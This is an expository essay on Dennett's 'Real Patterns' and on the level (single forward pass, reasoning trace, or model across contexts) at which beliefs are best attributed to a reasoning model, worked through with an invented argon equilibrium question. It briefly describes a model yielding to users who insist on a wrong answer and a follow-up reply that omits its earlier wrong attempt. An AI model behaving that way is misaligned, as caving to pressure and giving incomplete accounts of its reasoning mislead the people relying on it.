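# Real patterns and the level at which to attribute beliefs to a reasoning model

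## What a reasoning model does, and the levels at which it can be described

A reasoning model is a computer program that answers questions in text and is trained to write out a long stretch of working before each answer. People often explain an answer by naming a belief, for example that the model chose B because it thinks the extra gas makes no difference. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) gave the best-known defence of such explanations. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he argued that a pattern found this way is real if it shortens the description of what the system does. It is usually clear whose beliefs we mean when we explain a person's behaviour, but less clear with a reasoning model, because an observer can describe the same program one word at a time, one answer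 at a time, or over thousands of separate conversations, and the beliefs attributed at each level may differ.

In this debate, the word "belief" has an undemanding meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) reports that philosophers usually use it for taking something to be the case, with or without reflection. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as that one has a head or that the coffee mug is on the desk. Whether a model feels anything is a separate question.

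### From the text so far to the next word

The core of the program is a neural network, which one can think of as a very large formula containing billions of fixed numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights. The network processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a numeral or a punctuation mark. One run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a forward pass over "The cat sat on the" gives some probability to "mat", some to "banana" and some to "aardvark".

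The pass does not pick one of them. A second and much simpler step, sampling, draws a token at random, with the likelier tokens more likely to come up. The program attaches that token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(0) is the user's input, S(k) is the text after k cycles, M is the network together with the random draw, and ⊕ means "put on the end". Several thousand rounds of this may go by before an answer appears.

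The network's context at a given round is all the text it has to work from, which is often more than the user's question. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026), a paper on companion chatbots, lists earlier conversation, stored memories, retrieved information and operator instructions as possible parts of a context, all of which the model processes afresh for each reply.

A reasoning model's weights stay fixed while it generates text, so its thousandth prediction can differ from its first only because the text has changed. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in each interval. The person could still solve a hard problem by writing intermediate results on the board. But someone who read only the board would miss the calculations done within each interval, and might misread an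 abbreviation that only the writer understood.

The network does a lot of computation within each interval. For each token, it computes lists of numbers that encode what the token contributes in its place, and later passes look these lists up through a mechanism called attention. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. The program normally stores the lists in a cache to avoid computing them again.

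These two accounts agree on the engineering. Levy and colleagues note that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same model, given the same transcript, rebuilds very nearly the same numbers. But Levy and colleagues treat the tokens as the only thing that lasts from one cycle to the next, while Beckmann and Butlin think the internal numbers sustain something like beliefs and intentions, which the transcript alone does not preserve. Anyone who wants to say what a model believes at a certain token can therefore consult two sources, the words so far and the far larger set of internal numbers computed from them.

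### A question about argon

Here is an invented multiple-choice question. A sealed steel flask holds a brown gas, nitrogen dioxide, in balance with a colourless one, dinitrogen tetroxide. Pairs of brown molecules keep joining into colourless ones, which keep splitting back. Someone pumps in argon, which reacts with neither gas, while the volume and temperature stay fixed. What happens to the amount of nitrogen dioxide? (A) It rises. (B) It stays the same. (C) It falls. (D) It drops to zero.

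The right answer is B. The school chemistry rule that higher pressure favours the side with fewer molecules refers to the pressure of the reacting gases, which adding argon to a rigid flask doesn't change. C is tempting because argon does raise the total pressure.

A reasoning model receives this question and produces 2,000 tokens, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives the letter. This length is realistic, since OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem. Suppose the trace restates the question and, at about token 600, reaches the sentence "Higher pressure favours fewer molecules, so the answer should be C." At about token 1,100 it rejects this because the volume is fixed, so the pressure of the two reacting gases has not changed. The rest of the trace checks this against the equation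 for the balance and ends at B, and pass 2,001 produces the answer.

The network produces the trace and the answer in exactly the same way. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference between them mostly to training, which shapes the answer to read as a solution but often requires only that the trace help reach one. Outsiders may not see the trace, so many observers of the case have only the question and the answer, B. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models a summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, the thinking text of Claude 5 and later models is hidden unless a developer asks for a summary.

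An observer who can see all of a reasoning model's activity still has to decide how large a part of it to treat as the believer. The size of that part is the grain of the description.

The most detailed level of description is a single forward pass. The pass that follows the words "so the answer should be" takes the question and about 600 tokens of trace as context, and outputs only a list of probabilities for the next token, such as 0.81 for "C", 0.12 for "B", and the remainder spread over all other tokens. Its output, at least, does not indicate that the model will change course 500 tokens later.

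One can also treat the whole trace, from the question to the final letter, as the unit. At this level, the sentence about C is a false start within a longer episode, like a crossed-out line in a finished exam paper.

At the coarsest grain the unit is the model across many contexts. Here the observer puts the question a thousand times: in the original words, in other words, with the options in a different order, after a long chat about cookery, or from a user who insists that the answer is C. Even with identical wording the results vary, since an early token that happens to come out differently can send the rest of the trace elsewhere. For a fixed wording the chance of B is an average over all the traces the model might produce:

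P(B | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(B | question, trace)

Suppose that 80% of traces lead to B and give it a probability of 0.99 at the last pass, while the other 20% lead to C and give B a probability of 0.02. The model's overall probability of answering B is then 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.02, or about 0.80. So it is correct both that the last pass of the trace above gives B a probability of 0.99 and that the model as a whole gives B a probability of about 0.80.

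Two further units lie between these. A sentence of the trace, perhaps twenty tokens long, is usually the smallest stretch that can be true or false. A conversation is larger than a trace, but it is not just a series of traces. OpenAI's guide describes a set-up in which the reasoning tokens drop out of the context after each turn, while the user's messages and the model's answers stay. If the user then asks "Why not C?", the network has only the question, the letter B and the new message to work from, not the 2,000 reasoning tokens. Its reply may give a good reason without mentioning that the first attempt went to C.

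### Running the network and saying what it believes

There is an exact way to find out what the network will do after the words "so the answer should be", which is to run it. The run gives the probabilities and makes no mention of belief. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) separates mechanistic descriptions, which explain a system's behaviour by its internal state, from those that explain the same behaviour by goals and beliefs. A description of the second kind is an intentional description. Either kind is available at every grain:

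| Grain | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Run the network on the question and the trace so far, and read off 0.81 for "C" | At this point the model believes that C is right |
| The whole trace | Run some 2,000 passes, with a random draw after each, and record the text | The model first took the total pressure to matter, and then came to believe that only the reacting gases count |
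| The model across contexts | Put the question a thousand times and count the answers | The model believes that argon makes no difference, but gives way to users who insist on C |

The computation in a forward pass fixes the probabilities for the next token, but the statement "at this point the model believes that C is right" predicts much less. Someone who knew only this, and had never seen the weights, could expect the trace to name C soon, but could not tell whether the next token would be "C", "option" or a bracket. The case for treating the finest grain as the best place to find beliefs therefore has to rest on how well such statements predict, rather than on the accuracy of the computation.

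### Why the size of the unit matters

Philosophers disagree about what would make any entry in the right-hand column true. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. No particular item inside the system has to correspond to a given belief. Representationalism is the view that to believe something, a system must have an inner state that stands for it and plays the right causal role, for instance by being available for drawing conclusions and choosing actions. On this view, the belief is the inner state, and predicting the system's behaviour well by attributing the belief is evidence that the system has it.

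For an interpretationist, the right unit for attributing a belief depends on what is being predicted. At token 600, attributing a belief in C to the model predicts the next sentence well but the final letter poorly. An observer who wants to predict what the model will tell a student next week needs a general description of how it answers this question, not the sentence or the trace. If belief is whatever predicts well, each of these observers seems to have found a different belief.

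Part of the conflict goes away once we specify when the model held each belief. People change their minds too, and a student can believe C at ten o'clock and B at five past. But timing does not resolve the conflict with the one trace in five that ends at C. An observer may hold that the model believes B and made a mistake in that trace, or that a separate believer in that trace believed C. Goldstein and Levinstein consider an explanation of the second kind when they suggest that a session in which a model writes poetry and one in which it plays chess might contain two separate agents, each with its own aims. They also consider the opposite possibility, that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains outputs that look inconsistent. They regard instability in a model's outputs as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires at all.

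A belief chosen to fit a single forward pass will always fit that pass, but may predict nothing else. Perhaps this is why, in Beckmann and Butlin's summary of the interpretationist approach, the right entity is one that a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires can predict, "while not slicing the system too finely". Beliefs attributed to very large units, on the other hand, have exceptions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the beliefs of language models as far more dependent on context than those of humans or animals, and points out that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. So when a model behaves differently in two contexts, its beliefs may have changed or it may be playing a different role, and the outputs alone are often not enough to tell which.

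The representationalist has the same units to choose from, but the choice matters less. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's weights, which are the same in every context, might hold its standing beliefs, and that the numbers computed during a pass might hold its passing thoughts. Because researchers can inspect both, Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle for the representationalist. Instability is still a problem, since an inner state that steers the answers under one prompt but not the next is a doubtful candidate for a belief. Even so, whether a state is a belief depends on what it does inside the network, regardless of which unit gives an observer the neatest account.

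Those who follow Dennett have no such inner fact to appeal to, so they must compare the descriptions themselves. They need to ask which level of description best predicts a reasoning model when all the descriptions are tested on the same behaviour. If the forward pass, the reasoning trace and the model across contexts each support a good description, they must also ask whether only one of these descriptions is true or several can be right at once.

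## Dennett's argument that a pattern is real if it shortens the description

Comparing descriptions of a reasoning model requires a standard for when one description is better than another. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1991) proposes the best-known standard. Dennett asks whether beliefs exist, and works up to his answer through two simpler cases, a set of striped pictures with noise added and a grid of squares that switch on and off. His argument also relies on an account of prediction he published ten years earlier.

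### Three stances

In that earlier essay, *True Believers* (1981), Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing works as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, the prediction will fail and the observer has to go back to physics.

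The intentional stance leaves out the details of the design as well. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's original example, as beim Graben recounts it in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2018), was a chess computer. A physicist could in principle predict its next move from its molecules, and a programmer could predict it from the algorithm that weighs the possible moves. Someone who knows neither can predict it by treating the machine as a human opponent who knows the rules and wants to win.

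Dennett says the observer should assume that the system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available to it. The observer also attributes basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them. The observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, then assumes less rationality as necessary. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next stool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one.

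The same procedure works on the question about argon. The model has the question in its context, its training covered school chemistry, and we can suppose that it aims to answer correctly, so the observer predicts that it will answer B. This prediction takes a few seconds and doesn't specify any of the wording of the reasoning trace. If the model answers C, the observer needs a further explanation, for instance that the model correctly believed that the total pressure had risen and thought this was what mattered.

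The intentional stance is easy to apply even where it adds no predictive power. Dennett imagines attributing to the lectern he is speaking from the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there, which predicts that it will stay put. The prediction is correct, but we already knew the lectern would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives predictions that we could not get by any other practical method. Dennett therefore defines a believer as a system for which the intentional stance gives many reliable predictions. Such a system holds a particular belief if that belief occurs in the best, meaning the most predictive, interpretation of it.

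This definition seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so perhaps we would not be believers from their point of view.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But they miss a real pattern if they do not see that countless other movements and vibrations, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

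He makes the same point with a prediction contest. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and that he should pick up a bottle of wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away, and can't see how the human did it with so little information. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

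### Whether beliefs are like centres of gravity

In *Real Patterns* Dennett complains that philosophers allow only two answers to the question of whether beliefs are real: they exist, as viruses do, or they don't, like banshees. He had tried to find a middle position by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected from both sides. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, because the gravitational attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not really hold between two points, while Fred Dretske thought they were obviously real, because the sum of the forces does act through a point.

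Dennett separates two questions that this exchange treats as one. The first is whether abstract objects exist at all. On this question, a centre of gravity has no stronger claim than "Dennett's lost sock center", which he defines as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both points have exact definitions. The second question is whether an abstract object is a good one, worth learning about and using because it helps to represent real forces and properties. Centres of gravity pass this test, unlike the lost sock centre, and Dennett wants to know whether beliefs pass it too.

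Dennett concentrates on prediction, although he agrees that we also use talk of beliefs to sympathise with people and to organise our memories. He does so because he thinks our ability to interpret what people do depends on our ability to predict them. Prediction requires some pattern in the world to exploit, so he needs an account of when a pattern is really there.

### Counting the bits in a noisy pattern

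The article includes six small pictures, which Dennett calls frames and labels A to F. Each has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. The program that made them printed every row as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black. This gives five black bars, a pattern Dennett calls bar code. The program also added noise, so that some dots came out the wrong colour. The noise rates are 25% in A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F (also given in the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence*, 2008).

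Suppose someone wants to send one of these frames to a person who cannot see it. The simplest way is to give the colour of each dot in turn. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so this takes 900 bits. Dennett calls the result the bit map and compares it to quoting verbatim. It works for any frame, even one with no order. For frame D, however, the sender can transmit the rule for bar code followed by the exceptions, which is much shorter.

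Dennett gives no figures for the saving, but information theory makes it possible to work them out. If the noise changes a proportion p of the dots at random, the least that any method of listing the changes can cost on average is

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the binary entropy of the noise rate. At 1% noise it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081, and 900 times this is about 73 bits. The results for the other frames are as follows.

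| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits needed to list them | Saving on 900 bits, before the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

A plain list of positions would not achieve these figures. Picking out one dot among 900 takes ten bits, so listing nine exceptions would take 90 bits, which is close to the minimum, but listing the 90 exceptions in frame B would take 900 bits and save nothing. A better code uses the noise rate, for example by recording the gaps between exceptions and giving the most common gaps the shortest codes. Dennett allows for this when he requires that the list be "suitably encoded".

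The message must also include the rule. If the rule takes 50 bits to state, the bar code description of frame E is still 27 bits shorter than the bit map, while that of frame F is 50 bits longer. If the rule takes 80 bits, the description of frame E is also longer than the bit map. So in a very noisy case, whether the pattern counts as real can depend on how briefly the sender's language can state the rule. Dennett notes only that the description of frame F will tend to be slightly longer than the bit map, but a later refinement of his criterion, which Gładziejewski sets out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (2025), explicitly counts the length of the rule.

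Sending the letter "F" and letting the receiver look up the frame takes a much shorter message, but Dennett answers that this works only because the receiver already has the six frames. A general method has to be able to send any frame of 900 dots, and there are 2⁹⁰⁰ of these. Naming them all would require names up to 900 bits long, as long as the bit map. Each name also covers only one case, so a set of names can never express a generalisation.

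The idea behind these comparisons comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is significantly shorter than the series itself. Conversely, Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

The last clause implies that frame F may contain a real pattern after all. Dennett made the frame with a "random" number generator, a short program that gives the same series every time from the same starting number, and he points out in a note that such a series is not really random in Chaitin's sense. The pattern is real if the generator, its starting number and the bar-code rule fit into fewer than 900 bits, though no reader of the article could find it by looking at the frame.

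Dennett thinks a pattern can be real even if we can't see it. If someone cut frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a single character, we would see no bars, though they would be just as available to a creature with different senses. What we can see also depends on what we know. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, whereas a novice finds both boards equally hard.

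The philosopher John Haugeland objected that Dennett was using two definitions of a pattern, as something an observer can recognise and as something independent of any observer. Dennett replied in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993) that the definition of randomness unites them. Any series that is not random has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer would have to be the whole universe. This keeps patterns objective, but what an actual observer could notice now hardly affects whether something counts as a pattern.

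People don't always want an exact copy. Dennett describes three attitudes to the noise in frame A. Someone may want a list of every wrong dot, may want to know only that the frame is bar code with 25% noise, or may ignore the noise. To someone with the second attitude, frames A and C show the same pattern although many of their dots differ. Which attitude is sensible depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the observer can put into avoiding them. Two people who bet on the next dot using different patterns may both make money. Scientists likewise accept some error when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering because the calculations are easier.

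### From cells to a chess player

The second case is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At each time step, every cell follows the same rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell turns on or stays on. Otherwise, it turns off or stays off.

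Suppose three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The two end cells have only one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again. Anyone with enough patience can work out the future of any arrangement this way. In Dennett's terms, the physical stance gives perfect predictions here, because there is no noise and every cell is visible.

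Some arrangements seem to travel. The simplest is a group of five cells called a glider, which regains its original shape after four steps, one cell further down and to the right. An observer who knows this can predict, without counting any neighbours, that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells further down and 100 further right. An arrangement called an eater destroys a glider that runs into it. The two form a bridge, which dies from overcrowding and removes part of each. The eater then repairs itself, but the glider usually cannot.

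Nothing moves at the level of cells, because each cell is a fixed place on the grid, but a description in terms of gliders includes objects that persist, travel and disappear. Predictions about gliders are also riskier. "An eater will eat a glider" is true only if no stray group of cells gets in the way, whereas the rule for single cells has no exceptions.

The next level up comes from a proof that parts such as gliders and eaters can form a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any calculation that any computer can. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10¹³ cells. On a screen with cells one millimetre wide, it would be three kilometres across, and an observer far enough away to see all of it would see only a faint glow.

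Since such a machine can run any program, it can run one that plays chess against itself. Dennett asks us to imagine coming across it. Someone who guessed that it was a computer could follow symbols and machine states instead of gliders. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could go further and ask what the best move is for white. By Dennett's reckoning, the alternative is to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or about a billion billion applications of the rule. Predictions at each level are also less reliable than those at the level below. Debris may drift in and break the machine, so predictions about its symbols fail. Even when the machine works perfectly, the chess program may miss the best move.

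Looking harder at the cells would not reveal the chess game. Dennett compares the observer to a codebreaker with a new message, or a Martian watching the Super Bowl through a telescope, who has to find the right interpretation before seeing any order. The observer also needs a scheme for translating between arrangements of cells and chess moves, and the brief description of the game depends on already having that scheme.

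A frame's rule and its exceptions together restore every dot. The Game of Life is different because the starting arrangement and the rule already determine everything that will happen. The rule takes only a few sentences to state, so adding beliefs or chess moves cannot make this exact description any shorter. Gładziejewski restates Dennett's argument as a comparison with a record of every cell's state at every step, and a description in terms of beliefs or chess moves is far shorter than that record. Compared with the starting arrangement and the rule, its advantage is mainly that the observer has less to calculate.

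The observer also needs less information, but only if they do not care about the individual cells. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so four bits per square are enough and the whole position takes at most 256 bits, compared with about 10¹³ for the cells. How much less information the observer needs therefore depends on which behaviour they are trying to predict. The same is true of a reasoning model, whose weights, context and random draws together fix every token. Attributing a belief to the model does not shorten the exact description of those tokens, but it may let someone who wants only the answer do without that description.

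Dennett claims that the saving is just as great with people as with the chess player. We can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the nerve signals from his eye to his muscles.

### Whether the pattern needs a matching mechanism

Dennett says that everyone in his debate agrees that beliefs and desires predict human behaviour well, but they disagree about why. Jerry Fodor, whose position Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism", thought beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. On this account the inner pattern is clean, and actual behaviour is messy because of errors and other interference.

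A program made the bar-code frames in exactly this way, by printing perfect bars and adding noise to them. Dennett then prints a second set of frames that were made differently. A program first scattered black dots at random, most densely around five positions along the row and more thinly further away, which gave dark smudges without edges. It then repeatedly placed a window one dot wide and three dots high at random on the picture, and changed all the dots in the window to the majority colour. Stray dots gradually disappeared, and the smudges turned into bars with fairly sharp edges.

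No step in this process contained a rule for bars, yet the result is close to bar code. A careful observer could tell the two sets of frames apart, because in the second set the edges often fall a dot or so away from exact multiples of ten. Dennett argues that even someone who knows this can reasonably keep describing the frames as bar code, since that is the simplest description that organises the data. The second set shows that a clean pattern can arise without a clean process, but it is only an illustration and is not evidence about which kind of process produces human behaviour.

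Dennett thinks natural selection offers a reason to take the second possibility seriously. A bird's wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although those principles are not written down anywhere in the bird. Similarly, a creature may follow a good rule of thought because creatures that did so fared better, even though it contains no statement of the rule.

Dennett also offers an explanation of why beliefs look so sharply defined. The philosopher Paul Churchland had suggested that a spoken sentence is like a one-dimensional projection of a much more complicated brain state. Because words are discrete, they make the state behind them look more definite than it is. Language often forces people to be more exact than their wishes were, as Dennett had illustrated in 1981 with a customer who asks for some baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. If he is right, this is a reason for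 caution with reasoning traces, since the sentence "the answer should be C" would look equally definite whatever network state had produced it.

Even so, Fodor may have been right about the brain. In 1981 Dennett distinguished the claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he thought was established beyond doubt, from the claim that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He thought there was a good argument for the second claim. The argument is that the brain handles an unlimited range of situations with limited means, and language is the only system we know of that does anything similar. He even expected some loose version of the second claim to prove correct. But he objected to treating it as obvious, because we could give it up and still have every reason to accept the first.

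Dennett argues that beliefs, on this view, can be causes, although some readers concluded that they cause nothing. His example is a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people will come to believe what it says, and changing the meaning of the words will affect the size of the crowd far more than changing the colour of the letters. Someone who varies the beliefs and finds that the behaviour varies with them has found a cause in the ordinary experimental sense.

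### Davidson, Rorty and Churchland

Dennett called his view mild realism and placed it in the middle of a range from Fodor to Churchland. Donald Davidson stands between Dennett and Fodor. He agreed that the pattern is in what people do and say, and that two interpretations of the same person can be equally good. But he thought having two such interpretations was no more troubling than being able to give the same temperature as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius. Dennett thought the comparison fails, because readings on the two scales never conflict, whereas two good interpretations of a person may predict different things and each be right on some occasions.

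As Dennett presents him, Richard Rorty held the opposing view that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and that talk of beliefs seems to succeed because its users encourage one another. Dennett replies that astrology also has patterns and people who encourage one another, but people have got rich only by selling its predictions, never by betting on them. Talk of beliefs, he argues, predicts well in ways an outsider could check, for the same reason that a chart of the Maine coast helps a sailor there more than a road map of Kansas. In 1993 Dennett conceded that "irrealism" was an unfair name for Rorty's view and that calling his own view mild realism had been a tactical mistake.

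Churchland accepted that talk of beliefs is an impressive tool for prediction, but he expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop using it, at least outside everyday life. Dennett agrees that a description close enough to the neurons would predict much of what now counts as noise. But that description would have to follow billions of cells, so it would be hardly shorter than a bit map of the brain, and people would have little reason to use it. A third description, better than both, might turn up, but Dennett says he would gladly bet against it.

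Dennett states the general rule behind this reply in an endnote. When predictions conflict, those from the physical stance beat those from the design stance, which beat those from the intentional stance. The more accurate predictions are harder to carry over to other cases and have a "(usually unbearable) computational cost".

It is often feasible to compute a reasoning model's behaviour in full, since anyone who has the weights can run every forward pass. So Dennett's defence against Churchland is weaker here than it was for people, and more depends on his defence against the Martians. One run on the argon question does not show how many differently worded traces would also have ended at B, just as the exact movements of the stockbroker's fingers do not show which other movements would have placed the same order.

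## Whether two different descriptions can be equally right

Several descriptions of the same data can meet Dennett's standard for a real pattern. He argues that two people can interpret someone differently, make different predictions, and have equally good claims to be right.

### Two ways to bet on the same dots

Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the colour of the next dot in a long series. Jones uses the bar-code rule. The series is as noisy as frame E, so he is wrong a third of the time, and he allows for this when deciding which odds to accept. Brown has found a regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is much more complicated but fails only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, and that the choice between the rules is a matter of taste, since he is getting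 just as rich with far less work.

At even odds, Jones wins 67 of every hundred bets and loses 33, so he gains 34 stakes, while Brown gains 90. To keep up, Jones has to place about 2.6 times as many bets as Brown. If Brown takes three minutes to work out each dot and Jones takes one, Jones makes more money than Brown over the day.

Counting bits gives a different ranking because it ignores the time each man spends calculating. In a frame of 900 dots, a list of Jones's errors takes at least 823 bits and a list of Brown's about 258. Brown's full description is therefore shorter unless his rule takes over 565 bits more to state than Jones's. But Jones's description is still shorter than the bit map if his rule is short enough. Brown may have the better pattern, but he is wrong to call Jones's a mere appearance.

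Dennett adds that individuals rarely choose between a simple pattern and an accurate one, because evolution and culture have made most of the choice for them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that hunts insects has to track each one, while an anteater need only know roughly where the ants are. Scientists also give up accuracy for simplicity when they speak of a single gene "for" a trait, or assume that traders are perfectly rational and informed. Both simplifications produce many errors, but they make calculation much easier.

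### Two interpretations of Ella

In the next example, Brown and Jones are interpreting a woman called Ella. Each has a list of her beliefs and desires, such as the belief that she should get her queen out early at chess. The lists are broadly similar but differ in some details. Brown and Jones usually predict the same thing, but on one occasion Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not.

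Dennett asks what their records would look like over many predictions. He gives no numbers, but suppose that there were a hundred.

| What happened | Occasions |
|---|---|
| They agreed and were right | 80 |
| They agreed and were wrong | 6 |
| They disagreed and Brown was right | 7 |
| They disagreed and Jones was right | 7 |

Each man is right 87 times, so neither is ahead over the whole record. Someone who saw only one of the fourteen disputed occasions might think that the man who was right had a serious advantage.

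If Ella does kill herself, Jones can count his failure to predict it among the errors he expected to make. Dennett says this is no more ad hoc than what Brown does when he wrongly predicts whether she will order the steak or the lobster. That sounds callous, and a doctor would have an excellent reason to use Brown's interpretation, because Ella could die if a warning is missed. But this doesn't show that Brown's interpretation is the true account of what she believes.

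One objection is that the evidence would shift sharply towards Brown in the last seconds before the act, and that a close enough study of Ella might have shown it earlier. Dennett accepts both points. But anyone who studied her that closely would have left the intentional stance for the design stance or the physical stance, and both men had agreed to treat such details as noise in return for predictions they could make in practice.

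Dennett thinks some interpretations can be refuted. Someone might insist that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded, explain this by saying she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, explain that fantasy by something else, and so on. An interpretation that needs this kind of defence is wrong.

Brown and Jones remain tied only if their victories follow no pattern that either could use to improve his account. If Brown wins whenever the subject is money and Jones whenever it is family, anyone can combine the two interpretations and be right 94 times. If Brown had won all fourteen disputes, the only advantage of Jones's interpretation would be that it might be easier to use. So if an observer can easily predict from one interpretation when the other will fail, either the two can be combined or one is better. The prediction has to be easy, because an observer who needed a full simulation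 of Ella's brain to predict Jones's errors would have no use for either interpretation.

We can put this test in the same terms as the frames by writing the winners of the fourteen disputes as a series of Bs and Js, which takes fourteen bits. If a shorter rule gives the same series using only what an observer could know beforehand, the victories have a pattern. Fourteen disputes are too few to tell, since a short series can look regular by chance. Even a long series wouldn't settle the matter completely. Gładziejewski points out that no general procedure can compute the length of a series' shortest description, so nobody can rule out an undiscovered rule. In practice, we can say at most that Brown and Jones are level so far.

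### Quine's translators and Davidson's thermometers

The idea that nothing may decide between two interpretations comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Word and Object* (1960), he considered a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers say and do. Quine argued that two linguists could produce manuals that both fit all of this evidence but give conflicting translations of some sentences, and that there would be no further fact about which manual was correct. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. He compared people who share a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside each one.

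Dennett and Davidson both accept Quine's principle and extend it from the meaning of words to beliefs and desires, but they disagree about how much it matters. Davidson compares differing descriptions to two temperature scales, and the Ella case shows why Dennett rejects the comparison. The formula F = 1.8 × C + 32 converts any Celsius reading to Fahrenheit, but no such formula converts Brown's account of Ella into Jones's.

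In *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, the French philosopher Pascal Engel (1995) argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support our sense that minds are real, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to anything physical. Engel finds Davidson's version more realistic but still inadequate. The Ella case illustrates Engel's worry well, since Dennett doesn't say what in Ella makes two conflicting interpretations succeed equally often. Dennett could answer that the interpretations' records of success are objective whatever explains them, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks that Ella must either have intended to die or not.

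### Units, levels and rivals

Fahrenheit and Celsius readings have the same content in different units, so no bet could distinguish people who use the two scales. Brown and Jones are rivals because they predict the same events and sometimes bet against each other. Descriptions at different levels, like those in the Game of Life, fall between these extremes. An observer who follows single cells predicts which cells will be on, and one who follows the chess game predicts the next move, so their predictions are usually about different things. When their predictions conflict, the observer of the cells is right.

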